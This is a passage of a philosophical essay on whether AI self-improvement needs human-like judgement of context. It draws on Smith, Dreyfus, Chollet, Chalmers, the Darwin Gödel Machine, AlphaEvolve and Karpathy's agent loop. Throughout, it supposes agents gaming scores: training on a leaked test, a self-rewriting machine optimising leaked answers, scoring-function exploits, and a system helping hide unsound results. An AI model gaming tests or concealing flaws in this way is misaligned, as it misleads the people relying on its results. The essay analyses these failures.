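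An engineer could have the computer check the stick's serial number, but Smith could answer that the computer would still accept anything with that number. A convincing enough copy would fool a person too. Unlike the computer, though, the person understands that a stick can match the description and still be the wrong one, and would want to know if that had happened. The agent with the leaked test lacked this understanding, because it treated a high score as the same thing as skill at physics.

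Judgement also requires a system to question its own way of describing the world. Smith says that if a cup of coffee seemed to jump two inches into the air, he wouldn't believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, or that someone had bumped the desk, and look for the mistake. If necessary, he would change how he divided the world into objects and properties, which he calls registering the world. This is close to reframing. A sudden gain of 25 points on a physics test should also prompt a search for a mistake.

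Finally, something must be at stake for the system. Smith says a system with judgement must "give a damn", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher John Haugeland. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, a review of Smith's book, Schrier explains that a living thing is in trouble if it misreads its surroundings, whereas present AI programs lose nothing when they are wrong.

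For these reasons, Smith denied that any existing or proposed method would lead to judgement. Rule-based programs and neural networks both manipulate the representations people give them, and more data or computing power wouldn't give them a stake in the result. But he did not think that being artificial ruled out judgement. Mitchell thinks his verdict on existing methods is still true in 2026. Chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires, but in her view they have no self for which anything is at stake.

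Smith's conclusion follows partly from his definition. If judgement includes caring, then a machine that cares about nothing has no judgement, however good its decisions are. To show that its decisions will also be worse, Smith needs the further claim that a system with nothing at stake won't check whether its representations are true. That isn't always so. An autopilot doesn't care whether the plane crashes, but it can compare several instruments and ignore one whose reading doesn't match the rest. Its designers foresaw that an instrument might fail, though, and Smith worries mostly about mistakes that nobody foresaw.

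It is also unclear what evidence would count against Smith. According to the Drossbucket review, it is hard to tell where the book describes a specific mechanism and where it leaves a gap for a future theory to fill. Without a clearer account of caring, we can test whether a machine notices its mistakes, but not whether it has judgement in Smith's full sense.

### Common sense, tacit knowledge and general intelligence

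Common sense usually means everyday knowledge, such as that unsupported objects fall. Minsky thought that a few million such facts would be enough for a machine, but Dreyfus thought the real problem was knowing which of them were relevant. In 1984 the AI researcher Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project to write down more than a million of these facts, including that people normally wear underwear. By 2001, Brey reports, people no longer expected Cyc to solve machine translation. A machine can therefore have a great deal of everyday knowledge and still be poor at using it. Seeing why a leaked test matters also takes specialised knowledge, which many people with plenty of common sense don't have.

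Tacit knowledge is what people know but can't put into words, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Leibniz observed that people had never written down the most important skills in many trades, though he believed that they could. Sensitivity to context often relies on tacit knowledge, but it doesn't always. The researcher who spots the leak can explain exactly what is wrong with it, but couldn't have listed every problem of that kind in advance.

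Sensitivity to context differs from general intelligence, which is the ability to do many different kinds of task, because it can be limited to one field. A machine might be excellent at seeing what matters in a machine learning experiment but bad at planning a wedding. If the two were the same, the claim that an intelligence explosion requires sensitivity to context would mean little more than that an explosion requires intelligent machines.

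### Three meanings of "human-like"

A machine's sensitivity to context could be human-like in its performance, its mechanism or its values. To judge performance, we have to say which people the machine should match, since an average person and an excellent researcher differ greatly. A human-like mechanism might involve a body, practised skill and concern about the outcome. The machine's values are human-like if it cares about the same things as people do and holds itself to the same standards.

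A system can match people's performance without sharing their mechanism or their values. Suppose a laboratory trains a system on the records of 50,000 experiments and on whether each result later held up. The system can then spot unsound results in new kinds of experiment as reliably as the best human reviewers. Its mechanism is not human-like, because it has never run an experiment, has no body and isn't embarrassed when it is wrong. If a dishonest manager asks which of the unsound results would get past other reviewers, the system answers just as reliably, because it has learned to recognise bad results but has no objection to publishing them.

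A human-like mechanism doesn't guarantee good performance. A perfect simulation of an incompetent researcher's brain would have a human-like mechanism and still do bad research.

Dreyfus's positive theory is mainly about how sensitivity to context works. In his example, a teacher in a warm classroom doesn't review all the facts about the room. The teacher feels drawn to open the windows and doesn't notice the chalk dust in the corners, because experience has changed how the room looks to the teacher. Dreyfus found a possible explanation in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on rabbits. When a rabbit learns a new smell, its brain's responses to all other smells shift too, and each response reflects what the smell means to the rabbit, such as food. Freeman had programmed his model of this process on a computer, so Dreyfus did not deny that a computer could run it. But he thought the computer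 would still lack a model of human bodies, needs and culture, because nobody could build one.

For this to imply a limit on performance, Dreyfus has to assume that only the human mechanism could produce human-level results in the human world. Brey doubts that assumption for abstract thought, because people who are paralysed or have lost limbs can still reason. People might need a body to develop that ability, but that wouldn't show that machines have to develop it the same way.

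Values are harder to separate from performance, because a machine has to know what people expect in order to meet unwritten standards. But it can know a standard without holding it, just as a successful swindler knows what honest people expect. A machine could predict what a careful scientist would object to, then use that prediction to fix flaws in its work or to hide them.

Critics of AI often combine these meanings. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts human judgements, which express people's values and affect their lives, with a language model's judgements, which are predictions of likely text. This difference in mechanism and values doesn't by itself show that the model's decisions are worse. Logan and Braga list parts of human intelligence that the singularity's supporters leave out, including judgement, joy, morality and humour. A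 machine without joy, morality or humour might still notice that a test had leaked.

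## Whether designing better machines requires it

Human judgement may depend on having a body, a culture and a stake in the outcome, but these matter to an intelligence explosion only if machines can't do AI research without them. Sceptics assume they can't. To test that assumption, we have to look at what AI researchers do and whether anything else could guide the work as well as human judgement does.

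### The steps of AI research

Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to make its next model repair software more reliably. The agent has to choose a problem, propose a change, test it, interpret the result and decide what to pursue next. The table lists a decision the agent might face at each step and the main ability that decision requires.

| Step | Example of a decision | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Does "reliable" mean fewer failed repairs, or fewer repairs that break something else? | Interpretation |
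| Proposing a change | Which of thousands of possible changes bears on these failures? | Judging relevance |
| Running the test | Should the old and new models get equal computing time, although nobody asked for that? | Meeting unwritten standards |
| Reading the result | Did a gain of two points come from the change, from luck or from a flaw in the test? | Judging relevance |
| Deciding what to pursue | Is the model at fault at all, or do the failures come from badly written requests? | Reframing |

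Some of these steps need much less judgement than others. A program can propose changes at random and keep the ones that score best, and running a test is mostly routine once somebody has designed it. Interpreting the result is less routine, because a gain of two points looks the same whether it came from a better model or a flawed test. Questioning the problem itself also takes judgement, and an agent that never does so can waste a year even if it carries out every other step correctly.

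The case for requiring judgement is strongest when there are many rounds of improvement. For a single round, people can specify the test so carefully that the agent has little left to judge. Over many rounds, tests become less useful. Once every model gets nearly full marks, a test no longer separates good models from better ones, and agents that are better at raising a score are also better at raising it in ways nobody intended. Liu and colleagues warn that fixed methods of evaluation may become less informative as agents improve. The test then has to be replaced, and no score can establish whether the new one measures the right thing, so if people are no longer involved, a machine has to make that judgement.

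This is a good reason to think that a long run of self-improvement needs some sensitivity to context, but it doesn't explain why the sensitivity has to be human-like.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued that intelligence is always specialised for a situation. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human intelligence. Chollet concluded that nobody can make a mind arbitrarily intelligent just by tuning its brain, any more than a factory can raise its output just by speeding up the conveyor belt. The senses, the body and the surroundings would have to develop too.

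Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Chollet's essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that "all possible problems" includes worlds without any patterns, where a thousand heads in a row would not help predict the next toss of a coin. He argued that in a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others.

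His example is a coin with an unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, a rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2). This gives a half before the first toss, and about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. Someone who knew the bias from the start would predict only slightly better, and the rule works for any bias. But if heads and tails simply alternated, the rule would keep giving a half, while a person would soon spot the pattern. The person is a more general predictor than the rule, and a machine could be more general still.

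Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but he denies that it must need a lot or take long to gain it. If an AI needed three days to learn to control an octopus's body, the delay would hardly matter.

Chollet's other main argument is that civilisation, rather than any single brain, designs AI. Billions of people have produced books, mathematics and computers over thousands of years. Chollet argued that no individual could design an AI more intelligent than themselves, and he expected the same to be true of any individual AI. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the board game Go. Human players had accumulated a vast record of games, yet in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself, without studying any of those games.

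A machine can evidently do without some of the knowledge that a civilisation has gathered. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so a Go program never has to work out whether it is aiming at the right thing. Science has no such rules, and this seems to be a sharp distinction between learning Go and learning to do science, although Yudkowsky doesn't see one.

Chollet's view also gives weaker support than it seems to for the claim that designing better machines requires human-like sensitivity to context. If human intelligence is specialised for being human, it isn't specialised for designing AI, and a machine that was might do that work better than people, as Yudkowsky suggests.

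Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics, made a related argument against Chalmers in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). He held that intelligence depends on a rich, constant exchange with the world through the senses and the body, so it could not arise in a closed system. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the Global Brain. According to Awret, Heylighen also thought that nobody could simulate senses that evolution had refined over hundreds of millions of years.

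Chalmers replied that if a body and a culture are crucial to intelligence, designers can supply them by putting the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or by simulating its surroundings as well as its brain, though this might take more computing power. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values might slow an explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers answered that Heylighen's only reason was that values require a rich environment, and that an AI could have one.

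That is a fair answer to the claim that no machine could set off an intelligence explosion, although an AI that had to learn from the physical world would have to wait for physical processes to happen. AI research suits a machine better than most sciences do, because programs, training data and neural networks are already on computers. An agent that trains a model gets a real result, not a simulated one. It mainly lacks information about how the model performs later, when people use it for something its tests didn't cover.

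### Tools and the economy behind them

The software engineer Ramez Naam argued in 2010 that self-improving superintelligences already existed. One was the chip-maker Intel, where large teams of people and computers designed faster chips, which made the computers more useful for designing the next ones. Yet growth at both Intel and Google had slowed. Magnus Vinding quotes this example in *When Machines Improve Machines* and argues that human ingenuity is only one component of building new tools, because people also rely on an enormous collection of existing ones. Even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run into shortages of hardware and energy. Vinding therefore thinks the question of whether intelligence can explode is basically whether the economy can.

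Vinding adds that most machines and power sources already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so engineers can't double their efficiency more than a couple of times. Our cars would not go much further on the same energy, however clever we became.

Intel is a weaker precedent than it seems, because faster chips helped its engineers but didn't replace them. Answering a similar argument by Chollet, Yudkowsky pointed out that feedback loops differ enormously in speed, from reinvesting the returns on savings to the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. Software may also have far more room to improve than a power station. Davidson and Houlden guessed that AI could become at least a million times more efficient.

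Shortages of hardware and energy could still slow an explosion in software, but they would do so whether or not the machine designing it had good judgement. They are therefore no reason to think that the machine must judge things as people do.

### Improvement against a fixed score

A more direct test is to look for machines that improve themselves without human-like sensitivity to context. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber described one in 2003, the Gödel machine. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains, it rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, a number that estimates how well it will do. It can check a proof without any sense of what matters, because a proof is either valid or not.

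The Gödel machine is still only a theoretical idea, so it has not made any improvements. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, explain why the proofs it requires are impractical. Even an extra testing tool, which might seem certain to help a coding agent, may confuse the agent if the tool was designed for a different set-up. Whether a change is an improvement depends on context, so the designers would have to include all the relevant context in the proof's assumptions.

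Even a working Gödel machine would rely on human judgement, because people would have to choose its utility function. If they chose the score on the leaked physics test, the machine could prove that training on the answers would raise its utility, and would rewrite itself to train on them. It could also rewrite its utility function, but only after proving that the change was good according to its current one.

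Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with trial and error. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent reads records of its own tests, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system then tests the modified version on programming problems and archives it if it can still edit code.

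Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on the SWE-bench benchmark and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the Polyglot benchmark. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and ways of reviewing their own work. When the original agent made all the changes instead, the results were worse, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements.

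Beforehand, people had fixed the language model, the benchmarks and the rule for choosing which agents to modify. They chose coding problems because changing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so a higher score should mean a better improver. They used a version of SWE-bench from which people had removed the unsolvable problems. They also thought that language models had probably seen SWE-bench during training and that Polyglot was less likely to have leaked, which is the kind of suspicion the agent with the physics test lacked.

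Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has been used on programs closer to the foundations of AI. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists applications to data-centre scheduling, circuit design, and the code that chips use for matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of the work in training a neural network. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as keeping a population of programs. A language model makes altered copies of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually provided by the user, scores the results.

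*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) examines how people choose what the evaluator should measure. Eleven mathematicians ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months and have since published several papers on the results. Each experiment needs a problem description, a starting program and a scoring function that AlphaEvolve can't alter. The researchers found that users typically can't describe their goal fully at the start, and work it out by seeing what the system does.

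Experts inside Google had run into the same difficulty in earlier trials. One mathematical problem they worked on was to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in a space with many dimensions. They got better results by asking for a search program with a time limit than by asking directly for the best arrangement. They also saw scores rise without any progress, in some cases because a program returned an unexpected type of data that caused the scoring function to award an undeserved high score.

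Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, used the simplest score of all when he set an agent to improve the training of a small language model in March 2026. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which also made the training of a somewhat larger model 11 per cent faster. Schmid, in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, reports that the training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy had already tuned this code well, but the agent found things he had overlooked, including a missing multiplier in one part of the network. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents working on a version of the same task improved the score by about 2 per cent, from 0.998 to 0.978.

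That score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen, so a lower number means better predictions. Each experiment runs for five minutes, and the agent keeps the change if the score improves. Schmid remarks that this takes no human judgement. That is true of evaluating each change, but the setup relied on Karpathy's judgement. He chose the measure, wrote the instructions, and kept the agent from editing the data or the scoring code. He counted bits per byte so that a model couldn't appear to improve just by dividing the text into different units. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) reproduces a prompt for an agent of this kind, which describes it as an autonomous researcher but also sets its goal, which is to minimise that score.

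Kahn also points out that Karpathy's experiment was not quite recursive self-improvement, because the agent was tuning a much smaller model, not its own successor.

### Whether the judgement has only moved

These systems are counterexamples to the claim that every round of improvement needs human-like judgement. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran 80 rounds and Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments without anyone deciding along the way what counted as progress, though people had decided that in advance. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, observe that even the most sophisticated self-improving systems depend on outside benchmarks and on criteria that people devised. Karpathy thinks that agents can improve any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", but someone still has to decide which measures are worth improving. VentureBeat describes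 this as a shift in the human role from experimenter to experimental designer.

So in the counterexamples, people still exercise judgement when they choose the score. If they had to choose only once, the sceptic would still have a serious problem, because a chain of machines could then keep improving on that score, and the explosion would need no further judgement from anyone. Accuracy at predicting text comes closest to such a score. Companies have trained language models to predict text for years, and better prediction has brought better programming, translation and reasoning, although the score doesn't directly measure any of them.

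A single score would probably not stay useful, however, so someone would have to keep choosing new ones. An agent that solves half the problems in SWE-bench can double its score only once. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get its bits per byte down to zero. AlphaEvolve's users found that they often couldn't tell whether a score was a good one until they saw what the system did with it.

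Machines already do part of this work. Bäuerle and colleagues gave their mathematicians an AI assistant that drafts the scoring function from an ordinary description of the problem, and another that checks the set-up for known ways of cheating. The first drafts weren't always correct, so users tested them before starting a long run. Some systems revise their own scoring as they improve. Liu and colleagues describe one that builds new measures from detectors for specific kinds of failure and checks them against fixed reference examples. When its designers removed the examples, they found that an improvement in the agents' skills did not show that the new measure was valid.

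This resembles Dreyfus's regress of rules for applying rules. If a machine checks each new score against an older one, any flaw in the score humans originally chose can survive. If it has nothing to check against, its scores may drift until they no longer measure anything useful. But human researchers have no final score either. They realise that a benchmark is no longer reliable because its results conflict with other benchmarks, with what users report, or with what happens when somebody tries to build on the result, and a machine could use the same evidence.

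### Sensitivity of another kind

A long chain of self-improvement without people therefore seems to need some sensitivity to context, because something in the process has to recognise when a score has stopped measuring progress, though not necessarily in the way people do.

Suppose a laboratory has twenty physics tests, each from a different source, and hides nineteen of them from its agents. A new collection of training data raises the score on the visible test by 25 points but the average on the hidden tests by only one, so the system discards the data. The same check would catch data containing a translated copy of the visible test, or practice questions based on its answers, even if the system had no concept of a leak. If every promising collection failed in the same way, the system could retire the visible test and use another. This method is nothing like the good researcher's, but it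 would handle most of the same cases. It would still miss a flaw that all twenty tests shared, such as giving full marks to confident but badly explained answers.

A machine might also need some of the four abilities less than others. Interpretation matters while people are giving the instructions, but a machine that designed a successor for its own purposes would have no human instructions to misread. It would need the unwritten standards that protect research from error, but not those that make the work acceptable to people, since an explosion in Good's sense produces more capable machines whether or not we approve of them. Judging relevance and reframing are harder to do without, at least for a designer that doesn't have the billions of years that evolution took through blind trial and error. A machine that lacked both could keep improving its score on a measure long after the score had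 stopped indicating anything useful.

Anyone defending the stronger claim, that the sensitivity must be human-like, would first have to define "human-like". If they mean that the machine must perform as well as a good researcher, they need to show that a machine with poorer judgement couldn't compensate with hidden tests, many more experiments and the ability to undo its mistakes.

If those who say AI research requires human-like sensitivity to context mean that the machine must work as people do, they need to name a decision that the research can't avoid, and explain why only something with a body, or with a stake in the result, could keep getting it right. Dreyfus's warm classroom and Smith's USB stick are not decisions of that kind. If they mean that the machine must share our values, they need to explain why a machine without them would stop becoming more capable, since it might become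 more capable at things we don't want. They also need to define the sensitivity without referring to its results. If it just means whatever successful research takes, the claim is true by definition and gives no reason to doubt that machines could have it.

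## What would happen if machines lacked it: a halt, a ceiling or a narrow explosion

Suppose AI agents become better than people at everything in AI research except judging context, which they do badly. They write excellent code and run thousands of experiments a day, but they still accept a good score on a leaked test as proof of progress. It is hard to say whether such an agent would be more intelligent than a person, and some critics think the question has no answer. If they are right, it is unclear what would be increasing in an intelligence explosion.

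### More than one scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that a curve of rising intelligence needs a scale of intelligence on its vertical axis, and they deny that such a scale exists. On their account, intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are countless possible goals and environments, and many equally plausible ways to weight them. Thorstad lists the philosopher Jesse Prinz among those who doubt that general intelligence is a sound concept.

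In an invented example, a person scores 100 for programming and 100 for judging context, while an agent scores 300 and 20. The ordinary average puts the agent ahead by 160 to 100. Multiplying each pair of scores and taking the square root, which penalises a serious weakness more heavily, puts the person ahead by 100 to 77. The nature of intelligence doesn't determine which method we should use.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a similar objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't rank squirrels above us. Kelly expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind that differ from ours but don't rank above it, in "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion". (The Cambrian explosion was a burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago.) He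 also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so no single machine will beat us at everything.

Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* replies with an example from baseball. Running, throwing and hitting are separate skills, but every major league centre fielder is far better at the job than the blog's author because they are better at all three. A machine could likewise be more intelligent than a person by being better in every respect, however those abilities were weighted. Kelly's trade-offs don't rule this out, because a general machine might lose to a specialised one at each task and still beat people at all of them, particularly if it used far more computing power than a brain.

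This reply works against Kelly, but it doesn't tell us how to rank an agent that is far better than us at programming but has worse judgement. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have such uneven abilities, which they call strange intelligence. They argue that a bizarre mistake doesn't prove that a machine lacks outstanding general intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that people lack it. That is fair when we assess a machine as a whole, but when machines design machines in a chain, one recurring mistake can spoil every later round.

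### A capacity that improves itself

In 2010, Chalmers restated the argument for an explosion in terms of two capacities, G and H, without mentioning intelligence. G amplifies itself: a system with more G can create systems with at least proportionately more G. H is an ability we care about, and a large enough rise in G will always produce some further rise in H. If people can create a system with more G than they have, then G will explode unless something prevents it, and H will explode with it. Chalmers suggests programming ability as G and some specific reasoning ability as H.

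Thorstad accepts that this version may avoid the objection about general intelligence. It still needs a scale for G, and programming, like general intelligence, has many parts. But two systems are easier to compare on programming ability than on general intelligence. The proportionality thesis also remains unproved, though it now has to hold only for G.

The link between G and H can be very loose. Suppose H doubles each time G rises tenfold. G must then rise a thousandfold for H to rise eightfold, which takes 73 generations if each raises G by 10 per cent. H would still explode eventually, unless it levelled off however high G went. Chalmers thinks this kind of link is more plausible for some abilities than for others. Depending on how we measure intelligence, it might correlate closely with the ability to calculate and less closely with wisdom.

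Sensitivity to context could fit into this scheme in three ways. It might be part of G, so that machines without it couldn't keep designing better machines. It might be an H that rises with G, so that machines that became better programmers would also become better judges of context, and the explosion would go ahead much as Good described. Or it might be neither, in which case programming ability could improve rapidly while sensitivity to context lagged.

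Even then, Chalmers's reply about missing abilities might apply. An agent with poor judgement might build a separate system with good judgement, just as people who play chess far worse than the world champion have built programs that beat the champion.

Chess programmers can tell that a program is good because it wins. An agent trying to build a good judge of research would have no such simple test. It could have several candidates predict which experimental results will hold up, then wait to see which was right. This might work, but each comparison would take as long as the later experiments, and something would have to decide what counts as holding up.

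### If people supply the judgement

If sensitivity to context is part of G and nobody supplies it, self-improvement halts. The halt might come late, since agents can raise a well-chosen score for many rounds before the score stops measuring anything useful. But a laboratory could avoid the halt by having its researchers do the judging. Research would then continue, with a limit on its speed.

If people keep a tenth of the work, research runs at most ten times faster, as in the earlier example. If they keep a quarter, it runs at most four times faster. In general, if people keep a share s of the work and AI does the rest m times as fast, the speed-up is

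1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ m)

| Share left to people | AI does the rest 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.1 times | 3.9 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Making AI faster soon stops helping much. If people still do 25 per cent of the work, going from AI that is ten times faster to AI that is instant raises the total speed-up only from 3.1 times to 4 times. Cutting people's share to 10 per cent raises it more, even if the AI gets no faster.

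The limit applies to research effort, and AI's rate of improvement would probably rise by less. Suppose a tenfold speed-up works like having ten times as many researchers. If λ is 0.7 in the growth equations, some of the extra effort duplicates other work, and AI improves only five times as fast at first. Ideas also get harder to find as AI improves. With β at 0.4, the percentage growth rate falls back to its original level after AI has improved about 56-fold, or about 11-fold if the speed-up is only fourfold. The boost therefore fades unless people's share of the work keeps falling or the laboratory adds staff or chips.

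These limits already assume that people move to the scarce task. Imagine a laboratory with 100 researchers, ten of whom spend all their time choosing experiments and interpreting results. AI takes over the work of the other 90. If those 90 leave, the remaining ten can't judge any more experiments than before, and research doesn't speed up. If all 90 switch to judging and do it equally well, research speeds up tenfold. If they are half as good at it, the speed-up is 5.5 times. The laboratory could hire more good judges, but then the acceleration would depend on hiring and would not be self-sustaining.

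AI might also take over part of the judging. If it learned to make half of the decisions reliably, people's share would fall from 10 to 5 per cent and the limit would rise from 10 to 20 times. Each further halving would double the limit. Progress could keep accelerating only if people's share kept shrinking towards zero, because even a small part that never shrank would stop the acceleration.

An agent could also make up for poor judgement by running more experiments. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's experiments leads to an improvement, but only one in 50 of the agent's. If both run the same number, the agent makes progress a tenth as fast. In the equation Ȧ = k × A^r, this divides the constant k by ten but leaves the exponent r unchanged, so poor judgement of this kind delays an explosion without preventing it. The system with r = 1.3 would reach a singularity in 33 years instead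 of 3.3.

That calculation holds only if the agent can recognise an improvement, which the agent with the leaked test couldn't do, and if its success rate stays roughly constant. If that rate falls to one in 500 and then one in 5,000 as the problems get harder, r falls too, and progress may slow to a stop. Even at the start, the agent would need ten times as many experiments to keep up with the good researcher, and computing power may already be a bottleneck.

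Research that still needs people's judgement would not be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, because Good's machines design their successors themselves. It could still produce machines far more capable than people at most things. It would become an explosion in Good's sense if machines took over all of the research and kept improving.

### Growth spurts

A similar limit can arise within the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the computing costs of the two processes add up, then

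1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is the overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose that each process costs 50 units of computing at the start, and that AI makes the second one ten times as efficient every year. The total cost falls from 100 units to 55 after one year, 50.5 after two and 50.05 after three. Overall efficiency rises by 82 per cent in the first year, 9 per cent in the second and 0.9 per cent in the third. It can never more than double, because the first process still costs 50 units. If the second process had accounted for 90 of the original 100 units, the limit would have been tenfold.

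Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. AI progress might meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while, then stall when the other process becomes the bottleneck. A spurt can also end when the improving process reaches its own ceiling. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50 per cent of the maximum possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double.

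They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as in making a trained model run at lower cost. They expect it to help less with the overall design of a model's network, its architecture, because testing a new design is expensive. Poor judgement would probably widen this gap. An agent can time a piece of code without much sensitivity to context, but it may need a lot to tell whether the reasons a new design did better in a small experiment will also apply to a large model. A laboratory whose agents lacked judgement might therefore make very rapid progress in its first year and mistake it for the start of an explosion.

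Moving researchers to the process that AI can't improve would help, but perhaps not much. If the laboratory had split its researchers evenly between the two processes, moving everyone to that one would double the effort there. With λ at 0.7, the process would improve 1.62 times as fast as before. In the long run the whole system could improve no faster than that process, however quickly AI improved the other one.

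AI could make more difference if it helped even partly with the harder process. Each gain there raises the limit on the whole system, which makes further gains in the easier process useful again. But the acceleration would last only if AI's contribution to the harder process grew fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of improving that process.

A single spurt that doubled efficiency would fall far short of Good's explosion, but a series of spurts might amount to one if AI learned to remove each new bottleneck. The measurements that put the present feedback loop below the 15 per cent threshold can't be used to predict which of these would happen, because they cover the loop's current strength and not which bottleneck comes next.

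### A narrow explosion

Alternatively, sensitivity to context may not matter for G. If automatic tests can guide AI research well enough, agents could become ever better at programming and algorithm design while remaining poor at work that is hard to check.

Cunningham and colleagues model this by dividing AI's capabilities into narrow ones, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which contribute to the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so progress in algorithms can accelerate even if progress in broad capabilities does not. How fast broad capabilities improve depends on how much each gain in algorithms adds to them, and that amount may shrink, for example because broad capabilities need data that nobody has collected.

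In an invented example, three successive tenfold gains in algorithmic efficiency take 12, 6 and 3 months, and add 20, 10 and 5 points to a score for hard-to-check work, such as managing a hospital. The algorithms improve faster and faster, but the score rises at a steady rate of about 1.7 points a month. If the gains in points shrank by more than half each time, the score would rise more and more slowly even as the algorithms accelerated.

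Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the division is a strong simplification. Much of programming and mathematics is easy to check, so a narrow acceleration would have real economic effects. They imagine AI solving long-standing mathematical puzzles and finding new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields stays slow. They think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than one across all abilities.

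Some fields might lag even if the machines had excellent judgement. Kelly calls the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". Kelly argues that thinking about the existing literature could never reveal how cells age, because biologists don't have the data and would need many slow experiments to get it. The need for slow experiments limits what an explosion could quickly achieve in medicine, but it applies much less to AI research, where the experiments run on computers.

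A narrow explosion might not stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to raise benchmark scores could discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. The system might then use experience to gain the abilities it lacked. Chalmers likewise allows that the process could start from a machine well below human level overall, if it could improve itself. The agents' poor judgement would then be temporary, because they would eventually design algorithms that overcame it.

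If that never happened, the result would not fully match Good's description, since an ultraintelligent machine would also be a better judge of context than people. An average score could hide the shortfall. If the agent that began with 300 points for programming and 20 for judgement reached 30,000 for programming, even the method that penalises weakness would give it almost eight times the person's score, although its judgement would still be a fifth as good as the person's.

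A narrow explosion would still have the mechanism that Good described, because machines would be designing ever better designers of machines without human help. They would far surpass people in programming, mathematics and perhaps much of engineering. If they threatened computer networks, for instance, being bad at running hospitals would do little to reduce that threat.

People would have good reason to move into the work that lagged behind, where the tasks only they could do would limit the overall speed. If half the time needed to develop a drug went on decisions that only people could make, even infinitely fast machines could at most double the speed. If machines learned to make half of those decisions, the limit would rise to four times the original speed. Some parts of the economy could therefore stay close to a human pace long after AI research had stopped needing people.

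## Whether we must understand human judgement to build it

Human judgement would stop limiting the speed of AI research once somebody built a machine that judged as well as people do. The third step of the sceptical argument is that we don't understand how human judgement works, which is a reason to think nobody can build such a machine. Sceptics disagree about whether we lack a description of the skill, a science of the mind, a theory of one kind of inference, or a kind of mathematics that may not exist.

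### Knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell" (*The Tacit Dimension*, quoted in *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*). For example, we can recognise one person's face among a thousand, but we can't explain how, an example that Cisco's *Tacit Knowledge* repeats.

In *The Rise of the Machine*, the philosopher Charles Lowney (2026) illustrates this with a portrait of the campaigner Ida B. Wells made of many small photographs. If we study the photographs one at a time, we see other people and lose sight of Wells. Similarly, someone who tries to list the clues behind a judgement has to look at the clues instead of using them, and will always miss some. Polanyi thought that scientific discovery worked this way too. If so, research taste is one of the skills that nobody can fully write down.

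This argument counts against machines only if they can do nothing but follow instructions that somebody has written down. Cars now drive themselves through traffic. According to Lowney, Dreyfus had concluded from this argument that computers would never drive cars. The sociologist Harry Collins thought they would never drive through traffic, because he believed that takes social knowledge no algorithm can capture.

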